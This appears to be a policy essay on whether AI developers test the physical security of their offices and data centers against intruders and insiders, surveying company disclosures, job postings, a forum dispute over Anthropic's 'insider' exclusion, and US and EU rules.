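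Developers can more easily copy the practice of informing an outsider, but Y-12 shows that it matters a great deal who else is told. Nobody whose pay or reputation depends on the result should see the plan, which rules out the guard company and perhaps the security chief who hired it. The guard company can still consent through a standing clause in its contract, without learning the date, the door or the target. A lawyer or board member can keep the plan, and the developer can ask the testers to record who opened it and when.

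Developers can also borrow the idea of a design basis threat. If a company decides beforehand that a site must stop, say, RAND's level 3 attackers, the testers know how hard to try and the company knows what a failure means. Armed mock assaults would be much harder to copy. The NRC can draw on serving soldiers, a second guard force and equipment that simulates gunfire, and the plant's staff have rehearsed for the exercise. A testing firm that staged anything similar at a commercial data center, with guards carrying real weapons, could get somebody killed.

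A three-year interval is probably too long for a company that opens new buildings every few months. A single developer also has too few sites to produce a meaningful total each year, as the NRC does by testing a whole industry. Several developers could give their results to a trusted third party that publishes only the totals, with the cause of each failure recorded in more detail than "human factor".

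DORA also offers a way round cloud companies' refusal to let customers test their staff and buildings. When testing a shared IT supplier for one bank could harm the supplier's other customers, the law allows a pooled test, in which the supplier hires an outside tester and several banks take part under the direction of one of them. AI developers that rent from the same cloud company could ask for a pooled test of the building that includes physical entry. The cloud company would then face one team of testers, on terms it had agreed to, instead of a separate team from every customer.

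## What AI developers have disclosed, and what rules ask of them

Outsiders have little evidence of how well AI developers' buildings resist intruders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published the result of a test in which someone tried to enter its buildings, copy its badges or deceive its staff. Both companies write about their red teams, but mostly about their work on networks and laptops. They may well run physical tests without disclosing them, since a report on a weak loading bay would help intruders. But a developer could safely disclose how many attempts its testers made in a year, whether the guards had been warned, and how many findings it has yet to fix. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already publishes totals of this kind for nuclear plants.

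### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment first published in 2023, sets tiers of protection, called AI Safety Levels, based on how dangerous its models are. The third tier, ASL-3, is meant to protect model weights against most attackers. Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that this level should stop, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the model weights. The list is similar to the one for RAND's level 3, where RAND asks for tests of physical security.

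Anthropic considered six routes of attack, one of them physical, in which someone breaks into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coerces an employee into helping. It listed phishing and the theft of laptops and phones separately, as attacks on employees' devices. The recorder found at OpenAI sixteen months later was the kind of surveillance equipment Anthropic had in mind.

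Anthropic wrote that it had added more than 100 security controls. It covered the physical ones in a single sentence, which listed layered office security, monitoring, guest management and the secure destruction of storage media. It did not describe guards or locks at data centers.

Anthropic wrote that it regularly hires outside penetration testers and red teams, who "probe our infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could expose the weights. Infrastructure could include buildings, but security engineers usually use the word to mean servers and networks. Anthropic did not mention copying badges or deceiving staff as part of this work. The only result it reported was that earlier outside audits had produced important suggestions for improving its controls.

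Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, again lists physical attacks among the six routes. The section on model-weight security describes ten notable controls, none of which is a lock, a guard or a badge check. Several would still limit what a burglar could do with a stolen laptop. Anthropic checks devices, makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations.

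The last of these controls may make the office more attractive to an intruder. A stolen login won't work from the thief's own network, but it might work from an unlocked laptop at a desk if the office network is an approved location. A tester who got into the building could check whether it does.

That section of the report doesn't mention any tests. It marks a redaction on only one of the ten controls, the two-person rule, while the August 2026 edition marked redactions on six.

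Anthropic has advertised for a *Data Center Security Engineer* who would be responsible for disks from delivery to destruction. The job covers encryption, records of who has handled each disk, and rules for moving a disk from one category to another, such as from "new" to "sanitized". The engineer would also work with internal and external red teams to test the first version of this system. With the operator's consent, a tester could take a blank disk that the records list as sensitive out of the normal process, and the client would wait to see whether anyone notices that it is missing. This simple test would show whether a thief could take a disk unnoticed, which matters most if the encryption has failed. The advertisement describes planned work, so it isn't evidence that a test has happened.

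Another job posting, Anthropic's *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, covers physical security against "sophisticated and well-resourced adversaries" at all data centers built to the company's specifications. The lead must confirm that the security systems meet the relevant standards and customers' requirements, and measure how well they work, including any gaps in coverage. This sounds more like an audit than an unannounced test. The role's aim is more ambitious than that of ASL-3, which excludes state attackers that specifically target Anthropic.

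Anthropic's job listing *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* describes simulating advanced attackers against cloud systems, employees' devices and the company's own physical servers, sometimes together with the defenders. Experience with data center security or hardware attacks is welcome but not required, and the listed duties don't include entering buildings or deceiving staff.

Anthropic wants its lead for new campuses to hold operators to their obligations with "evidence rather than assurances". The lead would also run a formal check before each site opens, which Anthropic says must prove that the guards are in place, that the operator has adopted the agreed procedures, and that somebody is monitoring the alarms. The handover file contains test records and a list of remaining risks. The test records probably come mostly from acceptance tests, which check the equipment but not how the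 guards respond to it.

Anthropic's job advertisement for a head of security across the Americas asks for emergency plans rehearsed with local police. These rehearsals aren't intrusion tests, but through them the company would get to know a senior officer, which would help if it wanted to leave a sealed notice with the police before a night test.

### Whether Anthropic's standard covers data center staff

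In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the web forum LessWrong, started a public argument about Anthropic's security promises and people who already have physical access to the machines that run Claude. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) begins with the promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to resist corporate espionage teams. Claude runs in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic, so its weights must be there too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the executive's team could reach the machines, alter the access logs and extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic would then be breaking its policy.

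What Anthropic's policy covers depends largely on the word "insider". Since May 2025 the policy has excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have "persistent access" to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A technician who replaces faulty parts in an Amazon server running Claude has physical access to such a system. If that technician counts as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic has promised nothing about them.

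Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied on the forum that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud, and has made no exceptions. He declined to discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then said in an email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Both replies can be true if the same standard, with the same exclusion, applies at every site.

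Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Karnofsky's main worry about models of that generation was individual terrorists or small groups, and security that stops most opportunistic attackers would contain them. Habryka also thought an attempt was unlikely and put the chance that any of the three companies would try within a year at about 6%. The two disagreed mostly about what Anthropic had promised.

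Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with access to the weights. Counting the cloud companies' staff as insiders too might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. Habryka had asked several people, as well as Claude and Google's Gemini, and they all read the word as he did. Karnofsky was unconvinced but said he would push for clearer wording.

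Karnofsky later said he had taken the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, Anthropic should stop attackers such as a cloud company's technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights. His impression was that Anthropic met this standard, but he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners, and the decision wasn't his.

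The closest the company has come to an answer is an employee's forum comment that data center staff with only physical access are covered. The February 2026 Risk Report kept the exclusion, and its definition still refers to access to systems that process weights. It doesn't specify whether a partner's staff can be insiders.

The two sides also disagreed about what somebody with physical access to a server could do. One participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed this and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centers would need to resist them. He wrote that most of those measures were not yet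 standard. Habryka's argument seems stronger for a well-equipped team, because a review of who can log in doesn't show what somebody could do with the server's case open. Amazon's design probably gives substantial protection against a lone technician on a normal shift.

A test could settle some of this. With the cloud company's consent, a tester with a technician's badge and duties would try to extract a dummy model from a running server. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that partners hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including penetration testing and protection against insiders, but it didn't say whether that testing has ever started from inside the server hall. The client would have to decide beforehand what a failure meant. If the tester got the dummy model out, Anthropic would have missed its standard as Karnofsky reads it, but the result wouldn't count under the broadest reading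 of "insider".

### OpenAI

In *Security on the Path to AGI*, a March 2025 post, OpenAI reported that the security firm SpecterOps runs continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's "corporate, cloud and production environments". OpenAI uses these tests to find weaknesses and to improve how it detects and responds to attacks. "Corporate" here more likely refers to the staff's computers and accounts than to offices. OpenAI did not mention entering buildings or copying badges, and it gave no results.

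SpecterOps (2026) confirmed in a blog post that it had worked with OpenAI, again without describing the scope. The post was promotional, announcing that OpenAI had given the firm access to advanced models for defensive work. It explains that SpecterOps's strength is in what happens after an attacker gains a first foothold. One of its examples is a help-desk account that can issue login tokens for other systems. Its red teams may therefore start some exercises by assuming that an employee has already fallen for a deceptive message. Those exercises wouldn't test how well reception staff stop intruders.

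OpenAI also has its own red team. In a job advertisement for a security engineer to attack its AI agent products, OpenAI lists "open-scope" operations that simulate realistic attacks. Such operations have no fixed list of targets, so testers might be free to attempt physical entry, but the listed duties concern software and infrastructure.

OpenAI has also advertised security jobs for its data centers. The *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* works on vehicle barriers, secure doors, entry booths, and a system that combines alarms, door records and camera footage. The lead also carries out regular audits and makes sure guards know the emergency procedures. The advertisement mentions regular testing, but alongside maintenance and upgrades, so it probably means checking that the equipment works. The *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* would design door, camera and intrusion-detection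 systems and visit sites to assess them. Neither advertisement mentions unannounced attempts to get in.

Much of this work depends on other companies. OpenAI wrote that it works closely with its partners in Stargate, its programme for building very large data centers, so that physical safeguards keep pace with its models.

OpenAI has been more open about real attacks than about tests. In the same post, it mentioned a recent phishing campaign against its employees and said it had shared the attackers' methods with other AI labs. It is not known to have published anything about how well the fingerprint locks reported at its offices work.

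### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google seems to have said more than either, perhaps because it has run its own data centers for much longer. In a 2020 video about data center security, the company mentioned hiring outside firms to try to break into its sites and running other tests of its security rules from the inside. It did not say how many attempts there were or how they ended.

Google's 2022 documentary series *Hacking Google* also describes an exercise in which the company's red team deceived employees by sending them plasma globes, desk ornaments that plug into a USB port, and used the globes to get into the company's computers. The exercise was about ten years old by then, so publishing it revealed little sensitive information. Other developers could publish old results too. The exercise also supports the Illinois USB experiment's findings about people plugging in devices, though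 the globes came as gifts and were harder to suspect.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends roughly level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under the framework, Google aims only for a comparable level of security and does not commit to each measure on RAND's list, such as physical penetration tests.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud business, mentions periodic physical security reviews of its data centers. These reviews are closer to audits than to unannounced tests. They also matter to other developers, since Claude and OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's machines. Google's break-in tests similarly matter to Anthropic, and may be the best available evidence about the security of some of the buildings that hold its weights.

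Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have described any test of entry, badges or staff. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It's hard to see how xAI could know this without having tested physical entry, unless it meant only hacking. In its own 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much testing is worth paying for.

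### Standards and laws

None of the rules written for AI developers clearly requires an intrusion test. NIST's draft guide to AI data center security, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It places the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the personnel "beyond the scope" and leaves them to a related initiative. NIST published the draft for comment in July 2026, after the US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards.

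Leaving buildings and personnel to companion guidance is a reasonable way to divide a large job, but it means the draft omits almost everything an intrusion test examines, including the guards and the help desk. Guo and Tomlinson warn of insiders who abuse their access, of tampering with equipment in shared buildings, and of attacks on the servers' management equipment. Someone who talks their way into the data hall is well placed to do some of these things. The companion guidance could include a test that runs from the gate to the management equipment, which would cover the subjects of both documents.

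NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, already includes facility penetration testing, in which an organisation tries to get past the controls at a building's physical access points. The organisation chooses how often to test and whether to announce the attempts. Another control, on practical exercises in security training, suggests unannounced social engineering. Both are optional for federal agencies because NIST has put neither into its standard sets of controls, even the set for the most sensitive systems.

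Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53. That could mean anything from a few controls to most of them. A customer or regulator could ask whether the company has adopted facility penetration testing and, if so, how often it runs the tests and whether it warns the guards.

Among AI-specific rules, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to calling for physical intrusion and social-engineering tests. The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter calls for signatories to restrict physical access to data centers that hold unreleased weights to the people who need it, and to inspect those sites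 regularly for unauthorised people and devices. It also calls for email filtering against social engineering, and for red-teaming and outside reviews to check that the security works.

A company that followed all of this would probably test its physical security. But a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and the chapter doesn't specify how many intrusion attempts are enough or whether guards should know about them. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may never see the results. The email filtering measure also doesn't protect against phone calls to the help desk.

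California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights against theft. The law leaves the methods to the developer and does not mention intrusion tests or social engineering. Developers can also withhold details to protect their security. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that lost a disk of weights to a burglar might therefore not have to report it under this law. An authorised test that went badly would not count as an incident.

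New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had broader wording. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 asked developers to describe "administrative, technical, and physical" protections for their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original bill asked only for a description, which developers could write without testing the protections.

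Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether auditors would check physical security will depend on what the audits measure. If they mainly compare a company's conduct with its own published framework, only companies that promise regular intrusion tests will have to show that they ran them. That would put more careful developers at a disadvantage, unless customers or insurers start asking the others why they made no such promise.

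### The embedded evaluators

Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

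Neither company is known to have asked these evaluators to examine buildings, badges or guards. All four organisations specialise in how AI models behave or work internally, not in physical security. At OpenAI, evaluators could examine physical security only if the agreed scope included it. At Anthropic, METR's broader access may let its staff ask about physical security, but working alongside employees doesn't automatically entitle them to read the security team's most sensitive files.

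Evaluators could do useful work without breaking in anywhere. They could read the reports of past intrusion tests and check how many attempts the testers made, which pretexts they used, whether the guards knew about the test, and whether anyone repeated it after the repairs. Both companies' publication terms would suit this kind of review. It is fair to redact the location of a weak door, or to delay publication until a lock has been replaced. European bank supervisors already review red-team findings in a similar way.

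The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because a regulator can order a bank to fix what its examiner finds. METR can publish within the limits it has agreed, but it can't make Anthropic or OpenAI hire a tester. If a company had never run an intrusion test, an evaluator could still report that, which would be the first public evidence on the question from outside the company.
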